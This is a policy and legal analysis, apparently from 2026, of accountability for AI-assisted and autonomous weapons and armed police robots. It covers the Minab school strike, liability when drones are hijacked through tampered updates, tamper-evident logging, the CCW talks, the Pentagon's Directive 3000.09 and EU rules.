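There is strong evidence that an American missile hit the school, but the evidence about AI's role is weaker because the officials are anonymous and the Pentagon hasn't published their findings. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far establishes that AI independently decided to attack a school. The misclassification was years old, and a rushed officer working from a paper list might have approved the same target.

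Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that checks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter. Such a check was therefore possible, but leaving it out wasn't necessarily negligent, particularly if the Pentagon never asked for it.

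In September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's conclusion that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which goes beyond negligence. The mission also said that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was there. The officials' account of an old classification doesn't mention that intelligence, but both accounts could be true.

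Recklessness might have been enough for a conviction at the Yugoslavia tribunal, but it probably isn't under the Rome Statute's usual standard. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member of the International Criminal Court, although Iran could accept its jurisdiction over crimes on Iranian territory. "Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* says the UN report isn't binding but might support later cases in international courts.

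Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) called in March for the United States to investigate the strike on a school in Iran as a war crime. In October officials said that the Pentagon's internal report had been nearly complete for months, but that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release.

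There is not much of a responsibility gap in the Minab case, because people made all the small decisions that officials said added up to it. The analyst who used the wrong system probably deserves little blame, but the leaders who demanded so many targets while cutting the staff who checked for civilians may deserve a good deal. There is still an accountability gap, because none of them has had to answer for it in public.

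### Paying victims without proving fault

The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof wants states to pay without anyone having to prove that a particular person was at fault. In *War Torts* (2016), she argued that a state should be liable for serious violations of the law of war by its autonomous weapons. In a 2022 article, she proposed that states pay for civilian harm in war even when the attack was lawful.

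This would suit cases like Minab. The families would have to show that American missiles killed their children, but wouldn't have to identify which of a dozen officers should have noticed the playground. It would also partly answer Sparrow, since a body with money would always be responsible for the result, even if nobody deserved punishment.

A payment may become a fee for killing civilians. In the earlier illustration, shared compromise added an average of one wrongful attack a year across 1,000 machines. If each attack killed one person and the army paid $1 million for each death, its expected bill would be $1 million a year, or $1,000 per machine. That is a small sum for an army that pays $35,000 for a drone. Crootof's proposal would therefore compensate victims much better than it would deter careless armies, which is a reason to keep criminal trials as well.

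States would also have to agree to it, and those that fight the most would pay the most. They have shown no urgency about agreeing.

### Suing an American police force

Unlike the families in Minab, people whom police injure in the United States can use a federal law to sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. A court would probably judge an officer's use of a remotely operated robot by the same test of reasonable force that it applies to a gun. The Supreme Court ruled in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) that courts must consider the events leading up to the use of force as well as the final moment. This might help someone who argues that police should have sent a negotiator before an armed robot.

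The officer can then claim qualified immunity, which protects him unless earlier decisions had clearly established that such conduct was unlawful. The first people injured by armed robots will struggle to find an earlier decision similar enough to their own case. Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) also found in *Robocops to the Rescue?* that many departments have relatively little guidance on using robots.

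A city can't claim qualified immunity, but it isn't liable just because it employs the officer. The victim has to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation. If the complaint is about poor training, she usually has to prove that city leaders were deliberately indifferent to an obvious risk. A police chief who armed robots after several warnings that strangers could control them might be found deliberately indifferent, but one who had never thought about hacking might not.

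These suits become harder still when nobody in the police wanted the robot to use force. Most claims of excessive force rely on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. In *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989), the Supreme Court said that a seizure needs "means intentionally applied". Police had put a lorry across a road to stop a man in a stolen car, and he died when he hit it. The court treated this as a seizure because the police had meant the lorry to stop him. But if a parked police car slips its brake and pins a passer-by to a wall, the court said, he probably has an ordinary injury claim but not a Fourth Amendment one.

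A hijacked robot seems closer to the runaway car. The officers didn't mean it to attack anybody, and the intruder who did isn't acting for the government. The court required the police to intend the seizure itself, so a lawyer would have to show more than that the city chose to arm the robot and send it out.

The result might be different for an autonomous robot that hurt somebody without being hacked. If the city had set it to stop people who entered a certain building, it would resemble the lorry across the road, which also worked without an officer deciding at the last moment. Under *Brower*, seizing the wrong person by mistake still counts as a seizure if the police meant to seize somebody. So a robot that misidentified its target might still violate the Fourth Amendment, though no court has decided such a case.

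Victims without a Fourth Amendment claim can bring one under the Fourteenth, which protects people from arbitrary government action. They normally have to prove that an official's conduct shocks the conscience, and installing a software update late is unlikely to meet that standard.

They can also sue for negligence under state law, but many states limit what a city must pay. Texas generally caps the total at $500,000 for a single incident, so if one robot killed 12 people, an even split would give each family at most about $42,000. Texas cities are also immune from claims over how they choose to provide police protection, and a judge might decide that this covers the use of armed robots.

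The manufacturer may be a better defendant to sue. Under product liability law, the victim has to prove that a defect in the robot caused the injury. Poor security could count as a defect, for example if the robot obeyed anyone on its Wi-Fi network. The company would reply that the intruder's crime caused the injury, and the victim would have to show that such a crime was foreseeable. Published warnings about the same flaw would greatly help her show this.

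Military suppliers have a further defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned when his helicopter crashed, the Supreme Court protected contractors from liability if the federal government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of any dangers known to it but not to the government. A company that sold a city its standard robot would find this defence hard to use, because the city isn't the federal government. The defence might be stronger if the robot was built to a military design that the Pentagon had approved in detail.

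*Proposed Rules to Determine the Legal Use of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Platforms* (Sinclair, 2018) would restrict police robots' use of deadly force more tightly the more autonomous they are. It also proposes strict civil liability when an autonomous police device wrongly kills somebody, so the family wouldn't have to prove carelessness. This is close to Crootof's idea but easier to put into practice, because a state legislature could pass it without waiting for a treaty. The law would have to state clearly that an intruder's crime is no defence when a hijacked robot kills someone.

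### A corrupted update during a war

Suppose an army flies remotely piloted drones armed with small missiles. An intruder breaks into the manufacturer's network and hides malicious code in an update, which the company signs and sends out as usual. The next day, one drone stops responding to its pilot, flies to a market in a town the army holds, and fires into the crowd, killing 12 people.

| | What somebody must prove | Who holds the evidence | If nobody identifies the attacker |
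|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | That he meant to kill civilians and, to blame a government, that he worked for it or under its control | The maker, the army and intelligence agencies | He escapes trial, and no foreign government has to pay |
| Maker | That careless security let the code in; for a crime, that its staff knowingly helped | The maker | The families could still sue, though American courts would probably dismiss the case |
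| Buyer (the defence ministry) | That it knew, or should have known, that updates were unsafe | The ministry and its testers | An inquiry into the purchase could go ahead |
| Operator | That she knew about the tampering, or could have stopped the drone and chose not to | The drone and the control station | She may come under suspicion unless the records clear her |
| State that owns the drone | That it failed to take feasible precautions | The same state | It could still owe reparation for its own failure |

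To find an attacker, investigators trace the computers used in the attack, then the person who used them, and then whoever that person was working for. They can go wrong at any step. Malicious software that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained code imitating that of North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian intelligence officers. Intelligence agencies may also know who did it but refuse to say how they know, and their conclusion without the evidence is enough for a diplomatic protest but not for a trial.

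The state that owns the drone can reasonably argue that the attack wasn't its own act, because its soldiers didn't order the shot and the intruder wasn't working for it. The victims would have to show that the state failed in some duty of its own, perhaps by leaving the drone armed after a warning about the maker's network. But that warning would be in the state's files. If states wrote a rule like Crootof's to cover hijackings, the state would pay the families first and could then try to recover the money from the maker or the attacker.

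### The same update in a city

Now suppose an American police department has bought the same model and armed it with a small explosive charge. The same update sends it into a street protest, where it kills 12 people.

| | What somebody must prove | Who holds the evidence | If nobody identifies the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | That he knowingly tampered with the drone and was responsible for the deaths | The maker, the police and internet companies | Nobody stands trial, but claims against the others can continue |
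| Maker | That a security defect caused the deaths and that an intrusion was foreseeable | The maker, though a court can order it to hand over records | It may blame the unknown intruder, and a jury may assign him part of the fault |
| Buyer (the city) | A constitutional violation that its policy caused, or negligence under state law | The city and its supplier | It may still be liable for negligence, up to any cap |
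| Operator | That the officer intended the force, or carelessly failed to stop the drone | The drone, the control station and any body camera | The officer probably has a good defence if the records show a hijacking |
| State or federal government | That its own employees were negligent and the law allows the suit | The agencies that approved or paid for the drone | Immunity would probably block most claims |

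The families in the city have a better chance of getting answers, mainly because they can sue the maker and ask a judge to order it to produce its records. They may find that engineers had warned managers about the update server a year earlier. The families in the occupied town would need the army or the maker's own government to investigate, and either might prefer not to.

Victims might not get any money even if the attacker is identified. A foreign government that employed the attacker could claim immunity in American courts. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a case brought by an American who said Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. A 2016 law makes an exception to this immunity for terrorist attacks that cause injuries in the United States, but a judge would have to decide whether an attack with a hacked police drone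 qualified.

If nobody finds the attacker, how much the families can collect depends largely on how the state divides damages. In some states, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault. If a jury there assigned 70% of the blame to the unknown intruder and 30% to the maker, the families could collect only 30% of their losses. In a state where one defendant can be made to pay everything, the maker might owe the full amount.

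### Telling a real intrusion from an excuse

An army or police force that has killed the wrong people could say that its automated system was hacked. This excuse would be tempting because it presents the force as another victim and outsiders can't easily check it.

Governments already try to shift blame for strikes. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the Trump administration first tried to blame Iran for the Minab strike. Weapons analysts then identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran doesn't have. A false claim of hacking would be harder to disprove, since the wreckage would come from the force's own drone whether or not it had been hacked.

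Investigators would need several records from before, during and after the attack:

1. A digital fingerprint of the software the drone was running each time it started, to compare with the approved version.
2. Every command the drone received, with the time, the key that authorised it and whether the drone accepted it.
3. What its sensors recorded and, if it had a recognition model, what the model reported.
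4. What the operator saw on her screen and which controls she used.
5. The maker's record of who wrote, approved and signed each update.

A claim of hacking looks weak if the drone was running approved software and fired on a command from the operator's own controls. An intruder could still have stolen her key or taken over her computer, so investigators would compare the command log with the recording of her hands on the controls. The claim looks much stronger if the update contained code that none of the maker's engineers wrote and other customers received the same file. Investigators could also install the file on an identical drone with no explosives and see whether it stops responding to its pilot.

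Neither a valid signature nor a matching fingerprint would rule out an intrusion at the maker, so the maker's records matter as much as the drone's.

Anyone who controls a log can alter it, including the force that made the mistake. Engineers can make alterations visible by linking the entries together. With H as a function that turns any data into a short code, each entry gets a code that depends on the one before:

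code for entry n = H(code for entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

If somebody changes entry 500, its code and the code of every later entry change too. The force could still hide the change by recalculating all those codes. To guard against this, the system could send its latest code every few minutes to a court, an inspector or another outside body. The code would reveal no military secrets, but the outside body could later use it to check that nobody had rewritten the entries up to that point.

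An intruder who controls a drone's main software might put false information in its log as the drone writes it, so the recorder should take signals directly from the radio, motors and firing circuit where possible. A drone that explodes destroys its recorder, and the data is lost unless the drone has already sent it elsewhere, which jamming may prevent.

When records are missing, investigators may be unable to tell a hack from a cover-up. It seems fair to make a force that claims it was hacked prove it, because the force chose the equipment and could have kept the logs. An officer on trial should still get the benefit of the doubt, since she may have had no say in the equipment or the logs. If the force has to compensate victims without proof of fault, they needn't wait for investigators to establish what happened, and the force would gain much less by falsely claiming a hack.

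## Whether to ban, restrict or rely on existing law

Trials and compensation come after somebody has been hurt. Governments can also decide beforehand which armed machines to allow. They could ban some, restrict them, or rely on existing law.

A ban protects well against hijacking of the weapons it covers, because an intruder can't fire a weapon that the army or police don't have. But the ban most campaigners want in war covers autonomous weapons that target people, so armies could keep remotely operated drones, which outsiders can also hack. A ban on armed police robots could cover both autonomous and remotely operated ones.

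Restrictions could limit where a weapon operates, for how long and against which targets, and require an army to test it before use. These limits would also reduce the harm a hacker could do, which is why Scharre and Vignard favoured similar ones.

Existing law barely addresses hacking. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to check whether a new weapon would break international law, but doesn't mention security tests. Weapons that an army can't aim at a specific military target are already illegal, and a lawyer might argue that a drone anyone nearby can take over is one of them. That argument gets weaker as the drone gets harder to hack, and it would probably fail for a fleet with a 0.5% yearly chance of being hacked.

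People who want to rely on existing law argue that it already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon, and that compliance with a ban would be nearly impossible to check. An inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for human approval, and an army could change that with a software update. That is a serious difficulty, but governments have banned weapons without inspections before. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before such lasers were in wide use, and armies have largely kept to the ban.

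### What governments agreed in Geneva

The CCW, the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, has 128 members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 2019 the members agreed on 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, a state that develops or buys an autonomous weapon should consider physical security and safeguards such as "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing". The principle doesn't specify how good the safeguards must be, and a state that ignored it would not break any law.

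A group of government experts agreed in September 2026 on the elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers only autonomous weapons. An instrument with that scope would leave out remotely operated weapons, even if they were easy to hijack.

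The treaty's Review Conference met in Geneva two months later to decide what to do with the experts' work. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty lost ground. Løvold wants a treaty himself, and some of his account of the closed meetings is second-hand. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within one year. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leaders of the push for the shorter deadline.

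During Friday night the majority made several concessions. It changed the "protocol" to an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts, and then to simply an instrument. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 on Saturday morning, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The conference gave the experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to recommend whether it should be legally binding.

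Russia has argued for years, in papers submitted to the experts, that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and doesn't need changing. Løvold writes that the Russian delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States has preferred voluntary commitments. In a political declaration it published in 2023, states promise to test military AI and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but the declaration doesn't require them to prove to anyone that they have done so.

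The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest. The restrictions in its 2021 position include limits on the targets, area and duration of an attack, and a requirement that a person be able to intervene. The limits would help contain a hijacked weapon. The ban on unpredictable weapons would do less to protect against hacking, because a weapon with a hidden flaw can behave predictably in every test until somebody exploits the flaw.

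In October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Red Cross cited that number after the conference and said states had missed an opportunity, A News reports. At least 35 of those states can't be CCW members, since the treaty has only 128. Press reports put the number of states that wanted binding rules in Geneva at around 100. The vote shows wide support for negotiations but probably overstates support for a binding treaty.

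Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people will now have to work outside the CCW. Nakamitsu is right that a treaty is still possible, but Russia or the United States can block one in 2028 in the same way as in 2026.

States could bypass them, as they did with the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty could be much stricter, but it wouldn't bind the states that stayed out, which would probably include several of the largest makers of autonomous weapons. It might not hold in a crisis either. Since 2025, five European countries that border Russia have left the mine treaty because they feared an invasion.

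### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) contains some of the most detailed official rules on hacking, covering both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Designers must ensure that people can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. Otherwise, it must stop or request instructions from its operator.

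The directive defines failure to include cyberattacks, infiltration of suppliers, jamming, spoofing and decoys, as well as ordinary malfunctions. The armed services must test weapons under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and this testing must include repeated cybersecurity tests. Protection against tampering must match the harm an unauthorised person could cause by interfering. Once a weapon is in use, the service that owns it must watch for changes that call for new tests.

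Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, before formal development and again before troops receive them. The officials must verify, among other things, that the cybersecurity measures are in place and that testers have considered what an enemy might do. The weapon goes through the review again if a later version has substantially different algorithms or targets, or if the enemy is expected to use substantially different countermeasures.

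These rules are good in principle, but they have several gaps. Guns that defend a base or ship against incoming weapons don't need the senior review if an operator supervises them. This exemption is sensible, because the guns attack objects rather than people. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. And the directive requires only an "acceptable" level of safety, which it doesn't define with a number.

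Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt from the senior review, as long as nobody intends to use them autonomously. This exemption is harder to defend. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of how the military chooses to use them. Its example is the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission but wait for an operator's consent before attacking. An intruder who changed that setting could make the drones attack without consent, whatever the Pentagon had intended. Whether a weapon needs senior review should therefore depend on what its software could do if somebody tampered with it.

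The directive also leaves out unarmed machines and munitions that an operator guides by hand. A small explosive drone with a pilot at the controls is arguably one of these munitions. Software like Maven, which helped planners choose targets in Iran, isn't a weapon system, so it isn't covered either. The three officials don't review any of these, though other Pentagon rules on cybersecurity still apply.

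The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it explains how to get autonomous weapons approved. The original version of 2012 did not require one either, but people often believe the directive does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel responsible for defences against drones who said in 2021 that a person had to authorise each engagement, and says he was wrong. In 2026 a Pentagon official made much the same claim in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop".

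According to Just Security, there are no reports of the United States deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon, though the Pentagon hasn't said directly that it has none. Outsiders can't check how strict the reviews are, because the department would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks of these weapons, including security risks. That seems harsh on the directive's requirements, which are more specific about hacking than anything the CCW agreed in 2019, but fair about who checks them.

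### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for rigorous testing, so the revision could loosen the rules, tighten them or do both.

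The memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without federal approval. This treats a supplier like Anthropic and a foreign hacker as the same kind of problem. A contract may well stop a supplier from switching off its model, but it won't stop a foreign intelligence service. Engineers also can't promise that no adversary can disable or alter a system, since even DARPA's HACMS proofs rested on assumptions.

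A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Hegseth, warning that rushed testing could lead to the deaths of American troops and of civilians in countries that host them (Gallego, 2026). He also worried that an enemy might cause such deaths on purpose. If a foreign government tampered with an American weapon so that it killed people near an American base, the host country might close the base, and the enemy would have achieved what would otherwise have taken a war or years of diplomacy.

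Nobody has publicly reported such an attack, and Gallego offered no evidence that one was planned. But the possibility is a good reason not to assume that intruders would rather spy than shoot. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this danger and how it was balancing speed against protection from manipulation, and he set a deadline of 26 June for answers. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had heard nothing back.

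Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't attack their own side, but it is less clear that they would delay a weapon over a security flaw nobody has exploited yet. One reason for doubt is that officials dismissed some of the test results GAO described in 2018.

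The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, and Vincent does not mention one in a 2 December report on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous warfare. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or chosen not to publish the new text. The latest public version is from 2023.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. Liang describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting in June. It would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, so that a defence secretary couldn't abolish it with a memo. Weapons would have to let people intervene and take manual control, and would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would also have to report incidents to Congress and share details of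 its safety tests.

Records of target selection would help investigators determine whether a system was hacked or whether someone is falsely blaming a hack. The requirement for manual control has benefits but carries more risk, because it needs a communications link that an intruder could attack or an enemy could jam.

The bill relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against an enemy who adapts. Hegseth has halved the office's staff, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. An office that small could comply with the law by reviewing paperwork instead of testing the weapons by attacking them.

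Another part of the bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority to run operational tests, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That might speed up testing, but the officers who want the weapons would help decide whether they had passed. The House version of the bill is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. In October the two chambers had not yet agreed on a final text.

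### Rules for police robots

American police face no comparable national rule. In November 2022, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use remotely operated robots with explosives when lives were at stake and officers had no alternative. Har and Lauer (2022) explain in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* that the supervisors were responding to a new California law, which requires police to list their military-style equipment and get public approval to use it. A week later, after protests, the supervisors reversed the vote and sent the question back to a committee.

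Because of the California law, residents found out about the policy in time to object. The law requires police to explain a machine's purpose, cost and rules of use, but not to show that anyone has tested whether it can be hacked. A council could therefore approve an armed robot without learning that its radio link had no encryption.

The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on all robotic force against people. Its model rules would stop police from arming a robot, using one in a way likely to injure somebody, or threatening a person with one. These rules would have ruled out the bomb in Dallas and the tear gas in Lubbock. The Policing Project lists hacking among the reasons people oppose armed robots, but its own main reasons are weak oversight of police and the lack of research on how such robots affect people.

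The moratorium could last until a task force sets standards for safety, accuracy and data security. The task force could also propose removing officials' immunity from lawsuits over carelessness with armed robots.

A moratorium might lead to more deaths in another attack like the one in Dallas, as supporters of armed robots would argue, but few departments may want such robots anyway. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, told Har and Lauer that companies had offered police deadlier equipment before and departments hadn't wanted it. The Policing Project also argues that a botched attempt to arm robots could turn the public against harmless ones, such as those that search for survivors.

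A few states have their own limits on armed drones. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015 but did not ban less lethal ones, and Vermont generally forbids people to arm drones. Laws like these cover aircraft, so they wouldn't have stopped the Dallas police from using a ground robot to deliver a bomb.

Federal law has concentrated on where drones come from. Under the American Security Drone Act of 2023, federal agencies generally can't buy drones from companies tied to China and a few other countries. Since December 2025, police departments generally haven't been able to spend federal grants on them either. That same month, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, though it later exempted some. Owners could keep flying the drones they had. Florida had gone further in 2023 by making police ground Chinese drones they already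 owned.

These rules reduce the risk that a foreign government could order a manufacturer to hand over police video or send out a malicious update. But a machine's country of origin is a poor predictor of whether a criminal can hack it. Ghost Robotics is American, and its Vision 60 robot dog accepted commands without checking who had sent them. The drone law also covers only aircraft, so it doesn't stop a police department from buying a Unitree robot.

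The Department of Homeland Security forbids officers from making arrests or searches based solely on AI output, which would help if a hacker planted a false match. However, MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the department's chief AI officer can now waive the rule if he documents his reasons and the exception is legal.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the most explicit legal duty to protect AI from hacking. Makers of "high-risk" AI must design it to resist outsiders who try to change how it behaves. Where relevant, they must address attacks that include data poisoning and adversarial examples. The high-risk category includes many police uses of face recognition, as well as police software that estimates how reliable evidence is or how likely somebody is to commit a crime.

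The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the German army's targeting software could be easier to fool than a German police force's face recognition without breaking the Act. If a company sells the same product to the police, the Act applies to that use. But police robots aren't on the Act's high-risk list simply because police use them or because they carry weapons, so the security requirements for high-risk systems might cover a patrol robot's face recognition but not the software that steers it.

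Police will also have to wait for the protection, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in summer 2026. They were due to start that August. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

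A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, may do more to protect robots from hacking. From December 2027, it will ban companies from selling most connected products with known exploitable flaws and require them to provide security updates. The law should cover robot dogs, but not products made exclusively for defence.

### Who has to show that a machine is secure

A duty to be secure is worth much less if nobody checks it before the machine goes into use. The rules differ a great deal on who has to provide the evidence and who gets to see it:

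| Rule | Who must show the system resists interference | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| CCW principles of 2019 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Legal review of new weapons | The state, but only if poor security might make the weapon unlawful | Usually its own lawyers |
| Pentagon directive, most autonomous weapons | The service that wants the weapon | Three senior Pentagon officials |
| Pentagon directive, semi-autonomous weapons | The service that wants the weapon | Pentagon testers and buyers |
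| Senate defence bill, if passed | The Pentagon | Its own testing office, with some details for Congress |
| California's police equipment law | Nobody, though police must justify the equipment | The city council or a similar body |
| Limits on foreign-made drones | Nobody, since the test is who made the drone and where | Nobody |
| EU AI Act, high-risk police systems | The maker | Usually itself; for some face recognition, a public authority |

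None of these rules makes an army or police force prove to an independent body that an armed machine resists hacking. The Pentagon's rule comes closest in substance, but all its reviewers work for the Pentagon. California has an independent body but doesn't give it any security evidence. In Europe, makers of crime-prediction software can generally certify their own products.

Armies have good reason to keep some of this secret, because a published list of flaws would help the enemy. But they could show the results to people outside the chain of command without publishing them. Members of Congress already see classified material, and an auditor like GAO could choose the testers and report to Congress in private. The public would learn only whether a type of weapon had passed, which is more than voters know now and would be of little use to an enemy.

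Police have less need for secrecy than militaries do, so a state could forbid departments to arm any robot until an independent laboratory had tried to take it over and failed. It could also require a new test after major updates. The maker would pay for the test, so small departments wouldn't need their own security experts. If no maker was willing to pay, the rule would in effect ban armed police robots.

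Any such rule would need to limit its exceptions for emergencies. The Pentagon can waive its senior review when the military need is urgent, and the EU lets police start using a high-risk system in some urgent cases before they have permission. These exceptions are understandable, but an intruder is most likely to strike during a crisis. A waiver that expired after 30 days and covered only a few machines would at least limit how many untested weapons an intruder could reach.
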